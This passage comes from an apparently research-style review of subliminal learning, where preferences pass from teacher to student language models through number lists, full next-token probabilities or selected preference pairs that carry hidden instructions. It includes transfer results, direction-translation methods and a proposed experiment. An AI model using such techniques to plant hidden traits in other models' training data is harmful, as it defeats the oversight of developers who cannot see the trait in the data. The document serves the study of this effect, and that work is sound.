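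In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose developers had varied the random initial weights, the order of the training text, or the text itself. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted a run as a success only when the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. In the table, "initial weights" means the random weights before pretraining, and the last column covers only successful runs.

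| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
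| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce. For Pythia models with different initial weights and text order, 5,010 runs succeeded, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. The typical gain was small, though one student in that group gained 61 points. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text, so ordinary distillation might transfer less. The OLMo students became hardly any worse at predicting text.

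*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between different base models, and its other results help explain why earlier tests could miss it. On the same 25,800 number lists, a student with the teacher's starting weights named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after the most restricted form of low-rank training. Since the effect can nearly disappear under one training method even when the models share starting weights, failure to find transfer between different models under a single method is weak evidence that such transfer is impossible.

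Tang and colleagues also found that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. CKA gives the same score whichever model comes first, so it can't predict a difference like this.

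Another result from Tang and colleagues weakens the case for forecasting from directions. Like Blank and colleagues, they found that traits that could steer a model also transferred best within it. But they could no longer detect this relationship once they controlled for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference. A developer can measure that by asking the teacher questions, without looking at its activations.

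### Comparing and translating directions

Two models could represent a love of cats in different coordinates and still treat it in much the same way. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo, using four animals and six emotions. They extracted each trait's direction separately in each model, steered each model with its own direction, and measured how much this helped it predict text that one of the models had written with the trait. If $L$ is the average loss per token, the improvement is

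$$\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}}-L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}.$$

Steering generally helped a model predict its own text, but OLMo's directions made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Directions from each of two OLMo versions made the other's text easier to predict in every case. On text that openly expressed the trait, the instruction-following version's directions reduced the loss by 61.3% on its own writing and 57.3% on the other version's. The benefit was smaller on the other version's numbers.

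Each model used its own direction, so the test required no translation between coordinates, yet it still failed across families. Even a perfect translation might therefore not let a trait pass through numbers, because the direction for loving cats may make 47 more likely in one model and less likely in another. That would not explain why OLMo's directions also had no effect on Qwen's openly cat-loving text, where they should have helped if they captured the same concept. Some of the failure may come from differences in writing style, or from directions that work well only on text like the model's own.

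Translating a direction is easy in principle if both models process the same inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be their centred activations. We look for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that best matches them, then apply it to the direction:

$$Q=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F,\qquad v_Y=v_XQ.$$

In the four-input example used to introduce CKA, this recovers the 90-degree turn and converts the direction (1, 1) into (−1, 1), which separates the turned inputs. The shared inputs make directions comparable between the two models, as shared weights otherwise would. When the models have different widths, researchers often fit an unrestricted linear map instead, but Bhattarai and colleagues prove that even a perfect fit guarantees matching angles only when the map itself preserves angles.

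A translation like this can work only if the two models arrange the inputs in similar ways. Bhattarai and colleagues cite evidence that the angles between representations tend to stay the same across models trained on the same data with similar design choices. Others have used this similarity to pass activations between networks and to translate between embedding spaces. These results are some evidence for a common geometry, but matching the overall arrangement of words or images doesn't establish that a direction for honesty or sycophancy will have the same effect after translation.

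In the OLMo results, students whose initial weights differed from the teacher's succeeded somewhat more often when they had been trained on the same text as the teacher (48%) than when they hadn't (37%). Training on the same text may have made the models' internal geometry more similar. But Tang and colleagues didn't compare the geometry of these pairs, so the shared text may have helped in some other way, such as by giving both models the same associations with particular numbers.

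### A possible reconciliation

Traits probably transfer differently in the owl experiment and in BIRD. When the training data have nothing to do with the trait, the student has to pick it up from side effects, which depend on how the teacher's weights happen to connect one kind of output to another. A student can do this well if it has the same connections, but usually not otherwise. When the data are relevant to the trait, the student can learn it directly from them. BIRD's students copy how similar the teacher's representations of real photographs are to one another, which doesn't depend on the teacher's coordinates, and they learn their own output weights from the labels.

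This is an inference, and the results of Tang and colleagues rule out its strictest form, in which unrelated data could carry a trait only through shared coordinates. Their experiments with full next-token probabilities support the rest of it. The student in these experiments never reads the animal's name, but the teacher's output includes that name's probability at every position. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a version that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, while some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model.

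Preference data provide similar evidence. A method called logit-linear selection picks existing pairs of responses in which a hidden instruction would make a model favour the preferred response. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits hidden in these pairs transfer to different student models. Ordinary text can carry faint traces of meaning that any competent model may pick up, while a list of numbers can carry far fewer.

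The type of input also matters in the way this account would suggest. Li, Ying and colleagues found that when the teacher and student shared a starting point, random noise transferred the teacher's skill with digits better than real digits did. In Qwen2.5-7B, random numbers produced a 90.8% preference for cats, while medical questions produced only 34.3%. Relevant inputs apparently have no advantage when transfer relies on a shared starting point, whereas BIRD needs images that vary in ways that separate robust features from fragile ones.

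Testing the idea on Chauhan and Shah's small network would take little compute, with robustness to corrupted digits as the property to transfer. Every student would learn to classify clean digits from their labels, so that it could use whatever hidden representation it ended up with. The experiment would vary whether the student shares the robust teacher's starting weights, whether it copies the teacher's auxiliary outputs or pairwise similarities, and whether it copies them on noise or on real digits.

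If the reconciliation is right, copying auxiliary outputs on noise should help mainly the students that share the teacher's starting weights, and copying similarities on real digits should help all students about equally. The mixed cases are harder to predict. If a student with different starting weights became robust by copying similarities on noise alone, relevant inputs would be unnecessary. If it became robust by copying auxiliary outputs on real digits, the relevant inputs would be responsible, and a loss that ignores coordinates would matter much less than BIRD's results suggest.
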